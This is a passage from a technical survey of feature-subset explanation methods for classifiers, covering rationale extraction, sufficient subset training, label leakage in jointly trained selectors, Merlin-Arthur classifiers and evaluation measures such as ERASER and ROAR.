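2. Score every word with an attribution method, such as the classifier's gradients, and mark the highest-scoring words or passage.
3. Optionally, train an extractor to predict these marks from the text.
4. Train a new classifier on the extracted words alone.

Each step is ordinary supervised learning, so there is no noisy gradient and no interlocking. The final classifier receives only the chosen words, so the others can affect its prediction only by influencing which words are chosen. But FRESH shares the weaknesses of the scores it uses. Applied to the lender's data, a top-two rule would extract salary and savings, and the new classifier would have to make its prediction without the features that show whether the applicant has any proof of reliability. The rationale would still correctly identify what the new classifier used, but that classifier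 would be less accurate. The rationale wouldn't explain the first classifier, which used the full text.

Treviso and Martins suggest a simpler alternative, sparse attention. Ordinary attention gives every word a positive weight, whereas sparse attention can give some words a weight of exactly zero and remain differentiable. The words with positive weights are the rationale. Accuracy on IMDB was 91.5 to 91.7 percent, almost the same as with ordinary attention. However, a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a word with zero weight can still influence the prediction. Deleting all such words may change the prediction, so the rationale is not necessarily a sufficient subset.

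Brinner and Zarrieß use one model for every role. It reads the full text and outputs the class probabilities along with a mask for each class, which gives every word a value between 0 and 1. To train the mask for a correct class $c$, the method makes two blends of the text with uninformative filler $b$:

$$x^c = m^c \cdot x + (1-m^c)\cdot b, \qquad \bar x^c = (1-m^c)\cdot x + m^c \cdot b$$

The first blend keeps what the mask marks as important, and the second keeps the rest. The same model then classifies both. The loss is low if the model finds the correct label in the first blend and gives class $c$ a low probability in the second. The blends are smooth, so no sampling is needed.

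The blends provide a gradient for the masks, but the classifier learns only from full texts. It never depends on a rationale, so it can't get stuck on a poor one, and there is no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall. However, the blends are unlike anything it was trained to classify, so its predictions for them may be partly arbitrary, as with the untrained mask token in the work of Hase and colleagues. Brinner and Zarrieß rely on their earlier finding that blending removes information gradually.

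Separate masks help when a text belongs to several classes. One of the two datasets contains 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labelled by which of ten hypotheses each paper addresses, and a single rationale couldn't show which passage supports which hypothesis. To select phrases instead of scattered words, the model spreads each word's value to its neighbours, over a distance that it also learns. On this dataset and a set of 2,000 film reviews, the model's masks matched passages that people had marked better than earlier methods' masks did, although the model never trained on the marked passages.

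### Sufficient subset training

The text methods mostly train the predictor to recover the true label. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train a network to find a subset that preserves the network's own prediction, and they do this for images as well as text. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a classifier $h$ two outputs. The first, $h_1(x)$, is the usual prediction from the full input. The second, $h_2(x)$, has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the subset $S$ contains the features whose value is at least 0.5.

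During training, every input goes through the network twice. The second pass keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the others with filler $z$. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The prediction loss compares $h_1(x)$ with the true label. The faithfulness loss compares the prediction on the masked input, $h_1(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, with the class the network predicted for the full input, even if that class is wrong. The cardinality loss sums the values in $h_2(x)$ to keep the subset small.

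The filler in the second pass depends on the kind of sufficiency the user wants, and can be a fixed baseline or random values. For the strict test over a small region, training uses an adversarial attack. The attack starts from random values near the original ones and repeatedly changes the free features in the direction that most damages the prediction, while staying inside the region. This only approximates the requirement that the prediction stay the same for every filler.

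The table compares SST with Anchors and SIS on images by average subset size, the percentage of subsets that survived an adversarial attack on the other pixels, and average time per explanation. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% of pixels, 97.5% survived, 0.1 s | 20.9%, 86.5%, 0.8 s | 20.3%, 88.9%, 119 s |
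| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1%, 4.3 s | 0.9%, 84.6%, 195 s | 0.2%, 77.3%, 262 s |
| SST | 1.4%, 99.3%, under 0.001 s | 13.0%, 90.4%, under 0.001 s | 0.5%, 80.9%, under 0.001 s |

SST is best on every measure on digits. On the other two datasets, its subsets are smaller than Anchors' and larger than SIS's. On ImageNet, almost one in five of its subsets failed the test, so a user who needs a sufficient subset would still have to check each one.

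The methods were also tested on different networks. Anchors and SIS explained ordinary classifiers, whereas SST explained networks trained against the same kind of attack used in the test. Such training can make a network more stable regardless of which pixels it keeps, so part of SST's advantage may come from the network rather than the choice of subset. Testing random subsets of the same size on the SST networks would show how much of the advantage comes from the network.

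For text, the gain was mostly in reliability and speed. All the models were based on BERT. When mask tokens replaced the other words of a film review, 98.1 percent of the SST subsets preserved the prediction, against 97.9 percent for SIS and 39.6 percent for Anchors. SIS took 15 seconds per review and Anchors 22, and Anchors failed to finish within ten minutes for a fifth of the reviews. SST took about a millisecond. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, the figures were 95.9 percent for SST, 49.3 for SIS and 40.2 for Anchors. But the SST subsets contained 39 percent of the text, compared with 13 percent for SIS and 10 percent for Anchors. (SIS subsets are always sufficient for the filler and threshold used in the search, so its low figure on SNLI suggests that the search and the test used different ones.)

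This training made the networks less accurate on most of the datasets. With adversarial masking, accuracy fell by 4.7 percent on ImageNet and 2.0 percent on CIFAR-10, but rose slightly on digits. On text, it fell by less than 1 percent. The training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, and more with adversarial masking.

The weight $\xi$ controls how small the subsets are, and it needs tuning. A high value gives small subsets that often fail. A value near zero gives subsets of about half the pixels rather than the full set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur think this is because the values in $h_2$ start out scattered around the threshold of 0.5, and half of the pixels are already enough for the prediction, so nothing pushes the values in either direction.

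### Which model does the subset explain?

Most of these methods build a new model, so a bank can't use them to explain decisions it has already made. L2X is an exception because its selector learns from the existing model's outputs. Its predictor is only a stand-in that provides a training signal, and it may behave differently from the existing model, so running the existing model on the selected features is a necessary check.

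INVASE learns from the true labels, so *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats INVASE's own predictor as the model being explained. If the bank trained INVASE on its repayment records, the subsets would show which features predict repayment rather than why the bank's own model refused someone.

| Method | What the final prediction uses | What the selection learns from | Subset size |
|---|---|---|---|
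| Lei and colleagues | Selected words | True ratings | Varies |
| INVASE | Selected features | True labels | Varies |
| FRESH | Selected words | Scores from a first classifier | Set by the user |
| L2X | All features, in the existing model | That model's outputs | Fixed |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | All words | True labels | Varies |
| SST | All features | The network's own predictions | Varies |

The selected features are sufficient by design when the final prediction uses only them, although the selector still processes the whole input. If the prediction instead uses every feature, the claim that the subset is sufficient for the model can be false, as it was for a fifth of the ImageNet photographs.

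Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer for an existing classifier. The explainer sends a few words to a simple linear model, the "layperson", which predicts the classifier's decision from them. An additional loss term trains the explainer to predict the classifier's internal state, so that its choice of words reflects how the classifier works. To keep the two models from learning a trivial code, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's decision from the explainer most of the time.

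*DIWIFT* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trains a selector for tabular data without any predictor. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training example would alter a trained model's loss on separate validation data. The selector learns to keep a value if its presence lowers that loss. This identifies values that are useful for training, which is different from being sufficient for a prediction. For example, an unusual applicant's income might fully determine the model's decision about them but make the model less accurate for everyone else, so the selector would learn to drop it.

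## How can the choice of subset give away the answer?

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector processes the whole input before it picks any features. It can therefore predict the label and signal it through which features it picks. The predictor can then output that label based only on which features it received, regardless of their values. Researchers call this encoding, or leakage.

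In an extreme example from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was right for 96.0 percent of images. A single shade of grey can't distinguish ten digits. When they gave the same pixels to an evaluator model trained separately from the selector, it was right for only 11.4 percent of images, about as often as guessing.

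They chose the one-pixel limit by an ordinary tuning rule, trying limits from 1 to 200 pixels and keeping the smallest that brought L2X within 5 percent of the accuracy of a network that used the full image. Anyone else who tuned L2X this way could get the same useless explanations and see only a small loss of accuracy.

### A code made of positions

Jethani's *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* describes a selector that picks a pixel on the left of every picture of a dog and a pixel on the right of every picture of a cat. The predictor learns to tell the animals apart by the position of the pixel. The training objective rewards correct predictions and penalises each selected pixel, so it favours this code over selecting the pixels that show the animal.

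The number of possible messages depends on how many subsets the selector can choose from. With $n$ features, the number of subsets that contain at most $j$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i}$$

A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 subsets of at most one pixel, and the selector needs only ten of them to encode the label, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to the joint objective never selects more than one feature. A code that selects at most one feature already gives perfect predictions, so selecting more would only increase the penalty.

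Encoding also works when the label is uncertain, because each subset can stand for a different set of class probabilities. There are 307,721 subsets of up to two pixels, which is enough to encode for the predictor whether the probability of a 7 is 70 or 71 percent.

### Missing control-flow features

Encoding is harder to notice when the selected features are relevant but the choice of features also reveals the value of one left out. The control-flow model from earlier copies feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and copies feature 3 otherwise. A selector can pass on feature 2 in the first case and feature 3 in the second, and the predictor can repeat whatever value it receives. Every prediction is then correct, but feature 1 never appears in an explanation. At (1,1,0), the explanation is {2}, although keeping feature 2 and replacing the others with coin flips preserves the output only three-quarters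 of the time.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose branches lead to different sets of features. Leaving out the control-flow features, which determine the branch, doesn't reduce accuracy, because the set that the selector picks already shows which branch applies. Leaving them out also lowers the penalty for selecting features.

Their medical example is predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a protein in the blood, indicates heart injury. If the troponin result is abnormal, heart images may best predict the patient's risk. If it is normal, the cause may be outside the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector could show the heart images for some patients and the X-ray for others without showing the troponin result that determined which was relevant.

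The branches don't have to use different features. *Hide&Seek* gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks on warm and cold days. If dropped features are set to zero, the selector can drop the temperature on every warm day and keep it on cold days, and the predictor learns to treat a temperature of zero as "warm". If half the days are warm, the temperature can be missing from half the explanations. The paper proves that if a feature's only role is to determine which of several groups an input belongs to, the two networks can leave it out for the entire largest group without losing accuracy.

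### An evaluator that doesn't know the code

Testing the selected features on a model trained on full inputs is a problem because masked inputs are unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by training a new model on the selected features. But if the selector encodes the answer in its choice of features, the new model learns that code too, and its accuracy appears to confirm the explanations.

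Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator model $q_{\text{eval}}$ on random subsets. For each training input, a random mask $r$ keeps each feature with probability 1/2, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r))\bigr]$$

where $m(x,r)$ is the masked input. The mask doesn't depend on the input, so the positions of the missing features contain no information about the label. As with the masked training that Hase and colleagues used, the best possible model outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$.

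A real evaluator only approximates this. On synthetic data with 11 features, EVAL-X was compared with separate models trained on each of the 2,048 subsets. It underestimated how well the selected features ranked the inputs by their label, by at most 0.027 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

The approximation is less certain for very small subsets of an image. A random mask keeps about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 350, so a single pixel is unlike any input the evaluator was trained on. The 11.4 percent figure might therefore be slightly too low, but no evaluator could reliably recognise a digit from one pixel.

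REAL-X, a method for learning explanations, trains a predictor on random subsets of the input features. It also trains a selector to choose small subsets from which that predictor gives the correct label a high probability. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn to infer the label from which features the selector chose.

Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X to isolate the effect of the random masks. It is like REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. The chest X-ray task is to detect an enlarged heart. The table gives the accuracy of each method's own predictor and of the evaluator on the same selected features.

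| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, evaluator | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

Half of the X-rays show an enlarged heart, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The features selected by the three jointly trained methods therefore barely helped the evaluator, although the methods' own predictors did nearly as well as a network that used the full image (78.0 percent).

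The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in exactly the same way as the evaluator. Even so, its accuracy on digits fell by seven points. Its selector may have learned to exploit quirks of one predictor. Later work found that REAL-X can still encode the answer in its choice of features.

As a separate check, two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. REAL-X tended to select the edges of the heart, which doctors use for this diagnosis. The ranking shows that the regions REAL-X selected make medical sense, but a model could also rely on evidence that a radiologist would not recognise.

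On three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature for every input. L2X selected it for 24 to 62 percent of inputs, INVASE for 38 to 47 percent and BASE-X for 25 to 35 percent. But 3 to 11 percent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1 to 3 percent for INVASE.

Leaving out control-flow features barely lowered the evaluator's accuracy. On the first dataset, accuracy was 68.6 percent for REAL-X and 68.5 percent for BASE-X, although BASE-X left out the control-flow feature for about two-thirds of inputs. High evaluator accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is complete.

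### Random values in place of zeros

The drawback of training the predictor on random masks is that it has to handle every possible subset, including many that the selector will never choose. *Hide&Seek* (2026) keeps joint training and instead changes the values that replace missing features. If the café's missing temperature is replaced by the temperature on a random day, the gap is hard to detect, so the predictor can't treat it as a code for "warm".

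The first network, Hide, gives each feature a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The second network, Seek, predicts the label from the blended features

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\hat x_j$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a value of the same feature from a random training example. As in the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, blending avoids yes-or-no choices during training. The loss adds a penalty on the average mask value to the usual prediction loss. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

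A strong penalty at the start of training can make Hide drop useful features before Seek has learned to use them. The penalty's weight therefore grows during training. At step $t$ of $T$, it is

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

so it has reached only a quarter of its maximum halfway through. This schedule matters a lot. The paper measures success with an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant features and selects few irrelevant ones. The average F1 score on six synthetic datasets was 97 out of 100 with this schedule, 83 when the weight grew linearly, and 44 when it grew with the square root of $t/T$.

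On three of these datasets the label depends on a control-flow feature, which the paper calls a switch feature. Over 20 runs, Hide&Seek and REAL-X each found it for a median of 100 percent of inputs, compared with about 51 percent for INVASE and 58 percent for L2X. Because the feature divides the inputs into two equal groups, the theorem predicts a rate of 50 percent if a pair of networks uses a missing value as a code for one group. The rates for INVASE and L2X are close to that.

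Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train on 10,000 examples and explain another 10,000, nearly as fast as L2X, while REAL-X took 76 seconds and INVASE well over an hour. Some of the difference comes from network size and training length. Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE, and INVASE went through the training data 10,000 times instead of 500.

The results were less impressive on real features. The researchers took records of 30,000 credit card clients and generated artificial labels from them, so that they knew which features were relevant. When the label depended on the sum of four squares, INVASE had a perfect F1 score of 100, while Hide&Seek scored 67. The features include bills from consecutive months, which are highly correlated, so a method may predict the label well without finding every feature that generated it. But correlation doesn't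 explain the whole difference, since INVASE was tested on the same data.

When the client's age acted as a control-flow feature, Hide&Seek scored highest on all three tasks, at 71 to 81, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE and 52 to 66 for REAL-X. But 28 to 39 percent of the features it selected were still irrelevant.

### What random values can't rule out

The paper argues that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of Hide&Seek where each feature is either kept or fully replaced. The replacement values come from their true distribution given the kept features. The resulting input has the same distribution as real data, so the predictor cannot distinguish replaced features from kept ones.

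That argument treats the subset as fixed, but the selector chooses it after processing the features it then drops. The appendix acknowledges this dependence when discussing another way to generate replacement values, but the argument against leakage doesn't account for it.

Suppose, for example, that the label is 1 if an odd number of ten coin flips come up heads, and 0 otherwise. Any nine of these flips give no information about the label without the remaining one. An eleventh flip, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is unrelated to the label. The selector computes the label from the first ten flips, then keeps the eleventh flip if it equals the label and keeps nothing otherwise.

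The eleventh flip equals the label for half of all inputs, and the selector keeps it only in those cases. For the other half, a new random flip replaces it and equals the label half the time. A predictor that repeats the value it receives for the eleventh flip is therefore right 75 percent of the time, even though the selector keeps only half a feature on average and that feature is irrelevant.

The ideal conditions hold exactly in this example. The predictor always receives eleven values that look like independent fair coin flips, and it cannot distinguish the replacements from the original values. But the selector has discarded the values that would have pushed the predictor toward the wrong label, so the remaining values tend to agree with the label.

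The objective can also favour this solution. With a penalty of 0.1 per feature, showing all ten relevant flips gives a total loss of 1.0, showing nothing gives 0.69, and the code gives 0.61.

The actual method also departs from the ideal conditions, because it draws each replacement value independently of the other features and its masks blend values instead of fully replacing them. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as dropped, although 40 percent of its original value still reaches the predictor. A predictor could in principle also learn to detect blends, since an equal blend of two independent values with the same variance has only half that variance.

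The experiments give little sign that this happens. In synthetic data with correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features, Hide&Seek found the control-flow feature for at least 99.4 percent of inputs. In the original synthetic data, at most 4 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant, so it can't have relied much on codes like the one with the eleventh flip. On the credit data, it selected many more irrelevant features, and the reported scores don't show whether these were ordinary mistakes or part of a code.

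### Revealing features one at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define exactly what a selector must avoid. Their smallest example has two fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the predictor the following:

| Input | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
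| (0,1) | Feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | Feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| (0,0) | Nothing | 0 |

Each message corresponds to only one input, so the predictor is always right, even though it receives only 0.75 features on average. Given only that feature 1 is 1, labels 1 and 2 would be equally likely. The predictor can identify the label as 2 only because it has learned when this selector shows feature 1.

A selector has no label leakage if knowing that it chose $S$ adds nothing to the values in $S$:

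$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

The choice of $S$ can also reveal something about the values of the features left out, which is called feature leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. The selector with eleven coin flips breaks this rule because its choice depends on ten flips that it doesn't show.

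Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), enforces the rule by hiding the input from the selector:

1. Start with every feature masked.
2. Give the selector the features revealed so far. It either stops or chooses more features to reveal.
3. Repeat until the selector stops or reaches a limit on the number of steps. It can never take back a feature that it has revealed.
4. Predict the label from the revealed features.

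Each of the selector's decisions depends only on features that end up in the explanation, so a feature outside it can't have affected the choice. This approach works well for control-flow features. In the model that copies feature 2 or feature 3, the selector can reveal feature 1 and then whichever of the other two the model copies.

The disadvantage is that the selector has to make its first choice before seeing any feature values, so the choice has the same probabilities for every input. For the earlier loan model, it might always reveal the credit score first. If the score is above 700, it can stop. If an applicant has a score of 600 and a bank balance of 60,000, it has to continue, and the final explanation contains both features even though the balance alone guarantees approval. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this limitation can't be avoided entirely. If every combination of feature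 values is possible and the selector may show only one feature, its choice can't depend on the input at all.

Their rule is stricter than a truthful explanation requires. Suppose another selector shows the credit score if it is above 700 and otherwise shows the bank balance if it is above 50,000. When it shows only the balance, anyone who knows how it works can infer that the credit score was 700 or below, which is feature leakage. But the label does not leak, because a balance above 50,000 guarantees approval whatever the score. A selector that returns only sufficient subsets under the strict test can never leak the label of a yes-or-no model in this way, even if its choices reveal something about other features.

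To find out whether existing methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues created a problem with five pairs of yes-or-no features. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. The problem is small enough that they could approximate the lowest error any selector can reach without leakage at each average subset size. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted every label perfectly from two features, which is impossible using only their values. SUWR's error came close to the limit but did not fall below it.

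That experiment trained and tested the methods on the same 1,024 inputs. On separate test data from the synthetic control-flow problems, SUWR ranked inputs by their label better than the other methods, and it always selected the control-flow feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that codes learned in training may not work as well on new inputs. On the first of these problems, 20 percent of the features SUWR selected were irrelevant, compared with 42 percent for REAL-X and 10 percent for INVASE. However, INVASE missed the control-flow feature almost half the time.

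SUWR also works on small images. In one example, it correctly identified a pair of trousers from two patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The order in which it reveals the patches shows how the prediction developed. However, each step requires another run of the selector, so SUWR could be slow on large inputs.

### A helpful selector and a deceptive one

Another approach lets the selector use the whole input but adds an adversary that can exploit codes. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trains two selectors, Merlin and Morgana, and a classifier, Arthur. The names come from the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin picks part of the input to help Arthur find the correct class, while Morgana picks part to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which selector made the choice, and it can answer "don't know".

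In one example, Arthur has to distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands. Both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" when it receives only sea or sky, which forces Merlin to show the boat or the island.

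The same pressure also leads explanations to include control-flow features they would otherwise omit. For the model that copies feature 2 or feature 3, suppose Arthur repeats whatever single value it receives. At (0,1,0), the model copies feature 3, so the correct output is 0, but Morgana can show feature 2 and make Arthur answer 1. Morgana can fool Arthur this way on four of the eight inputs. Arthur can avoid these errors only by requiring more evidence, such as feature 1 and the feature that the model copies.

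Two error rates can be measured on test data. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to give the correct class when Merlin picks the features, and the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana makes Arthur give the wrong class. Each is taken from the class where it is higher. If both errors are low, Merlin's features must be informative about the class.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure this with average precision. Take a random input and let Merlin pick its features, then draw another random input that has the same values for those features. The average precision $P$ is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. They prove that

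$$P \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

Here $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. The factor $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain features Merlin could use to convince Arthur. It is 1 if the two are equally good at finding these features. The factor $\kappa$ describes asymmetric feature correlation, a property of the data.

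If both errors are 5 percent and the three factors are all 1, the average precision is at least 90 percent. With two equally common classes, features this precise contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit. If $\kappa$ is 6 instead of 1, the bound on precision falls to 71 percent.

An example with two classes of pictures shows what $\kappa$ measures. Class A has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. Class B has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish. Each particular fish or fruit appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help identify the class, and the precision is 50 percent. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that a fish means A and a fruit means B. This code is right for six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can use it to fool Arthur only on the picture of six objects in each class. Both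 errors are therefore 1/7, even though every individual feature is uninformative. The features that Merlin uses for one class are spread over six pictures of that class but concentrated in a single picture of the other, so $\kappa$ is 6.

For real data, nobody knows how to calculate $\kappa$ efficiently. It can't exceed the largest number of possible subsets in one input, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is small in practice, and conjecture that even if a dataset contained features that made it large, Merlin would find it hard to identify them. The theorem also assumes that there are two classes and that each input definitely belongs to one of them.

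They tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, by counting how many images of each class shared the pixels Merlin picked. The measured precision was always above the bound, which fits the assumption about $\kappa$. The bound was close to the measured precision for larger subsets but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one class.

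Another experiment tested whether the method could expose discrimination. The researchers used census records to train a classifier that accepts men and rejects women. They allowed Merlin to show only one feature and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate while the explanations looked harmless. When training required Morgana to fail at least 90 percent of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A much larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, so the discrimination no longer worked.

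The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data, because both are strongly correlated with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur the person's sex. Morgana can't prevent this, because the values themselves contain the information. The explanation shows that the classifier used marital status, but someone still has to recognise it as a proxy for sex.

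Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's hiring system. This Morgana would have to be about as good at finding features as the company's Merlin. A weak one would rarely fool Arthur, so a system that relies on a code could appear sound.

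## How can subset explanations be compared and scored?

Take the lender that requires one proof of means and one proof of reliability. One method explains an approval by salary and a guarantor, and another explains it by salary and savings. One test keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the lender still approves the loan. The first explanation passes, but the second fails because salary and savings both prove means. The other test removes those features, keeps the rest, and checks whether the decision changes. The first explanation now fails, because the applicant still has savings, a credit history and a home, which are enough for approval. The second passes, because the applicant has no proof of means left and the lender refuses. Researchers use both tests, and a method can look good or bad depending on which one they choose.

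### Known features and human annotations

With synthetic data, researchers write the rule that produces the labels, so they can check a method's choices against the features that matter. These tests showed that L2X and INVASE leave out control-flow features.

The answer key in this test may not match a correct explanation of the network's prediction. The rule describes the data, but a trained network may have learned something else, such as a feature correlated with the right one. The key also lists every relevant feature, while a minimal sufficient subset may need only some of them. For example, suppose the label is 1 if either of two features is 1, and both are 1 in a given input. Either feature alone is a correct minimal explanation, but the test counts it as only half of the answer.

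For real text, human annotations can serve as the answer key. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Requiring exact matches would be too strict, so one of its measures divides the number of words shared by the model's and annotator's passages by the total number of words the two cover, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If a model picks words 1 to 10 and the annotator marked words 4 to 12, they share 7 of 12 words, which is a match.

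Annotators often stop once they have marked enough text to justify the label, so a model that picks a different but equally good passage gets no credit. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for some of the test documents to reduce this problem. But people mark what would convince them, and the model may have relied on something else. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the annotators better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words that attention weights ranked highest.

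### Keeping the subset or deleting it

That last comparison uses one of two ERASER measures that need no annotations. Let $f(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and let $x \setminus S$ be the text without the words in $S$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_j - f(x_S)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_j - f(x \setminus S)_j$$

where $x_S$ is the text reduced to the words in $S$. A good explanation has low sufficiency (despite the name) and high comprehensiveness.

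For the lender, the subset of salary and guarantor scores 0 on both measures, and the subset of salary and savings scores 1 on both, so each is perfect on one measure and as bad as possible on the other. Comprehensiveness rewards including all the evidence, even duplicates, so it penalises a minimal sufficient subset whenever the input contains a second sufficient reason. It is a fair test of a method that aims to find necessary features, but not of one that aims to find the shortest sufficient reason.

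Both measures run the model on unfamiliar fragments of text. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials, the words chosen using gradients had a sufficiency of −0.138, which means the model was more confident with a fraction of the article than with all of it. This score counts as better than that of a subset that exactly preserves the model's confidence. The model's output may simply have been erratic, as in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

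A random choice of words is a useful baseline. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random words, while LIME scored 0.014.

### Comparing subsets of different sizes

Larger subsets usually preserve more of the prediction, and the full input preserves all of it, so a sufficiency score means little without the subset's size. In the earlier comparison on SNLI, SST subsets preserved the prediction about twice as often as SIS subsets but were also three times as long, so these results don't show which method chooses words better.

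One solution is to fix the subset size. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* used the same length for every method on a given dataset, between 10 and 30 percent of the text. It had to shorten the selections of two jointly trained methods because they tended to select everything or nothing. But a fixed size can force methods to include irrelevant features, as in the test that made L2X, SHAP and LIME pick five features even when only three were relevant.

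The alternative is to measure performance at many sizes. DeYoung and colleagues average their two measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, draw an inclusion curve, which shows how well an evaluator model predicts the label from the top $n$ percent of features as $n$ grows. They summarise it by its average height:

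$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim U(0,100)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid x_{\text{top } n\%})\bigr]$$

Taking the average means choosing to give every subset size equal weight. Subsets of less than 10 percent of the features then contribute only a tenth of the total, although these are the ones a person might actually read. The full curve is more informative than the average. It suits methods that rank features better than methods that return a single set, which gives only one point on the curve. A method with a size penalty can produce a curve if one trains it several times with different penalties.

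### Removing features and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain) was designed to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that affect the ERASER measures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proceed as follows:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under evaluation.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50 percent, with the average colour.
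3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and train five models each time to average out chance.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method, because the removed pixels carried the information. In a reverse version, the new model trains on the selected features instead of the others.

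Retraining can greatly change how much accuracy a model loses when features are removed. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an existing model's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a model trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 percent. Most of the first drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the model was trained on, not from lost information.

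They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative, using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the test had removed all 12 useless features.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) were no better than a random ranking at finding informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores of several noisy copies of the image, did much better than random.

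But ROAR measures what any model could learn from the remaining pixels, which can differ from what the original model used. If an image contains the same information twice and the original model used one copy, removing that copy doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They argue that measuring accuracy with several different percentages of pixels removed will reveal redundancy, because accuracy will drop suddenly once the last copy is gone.
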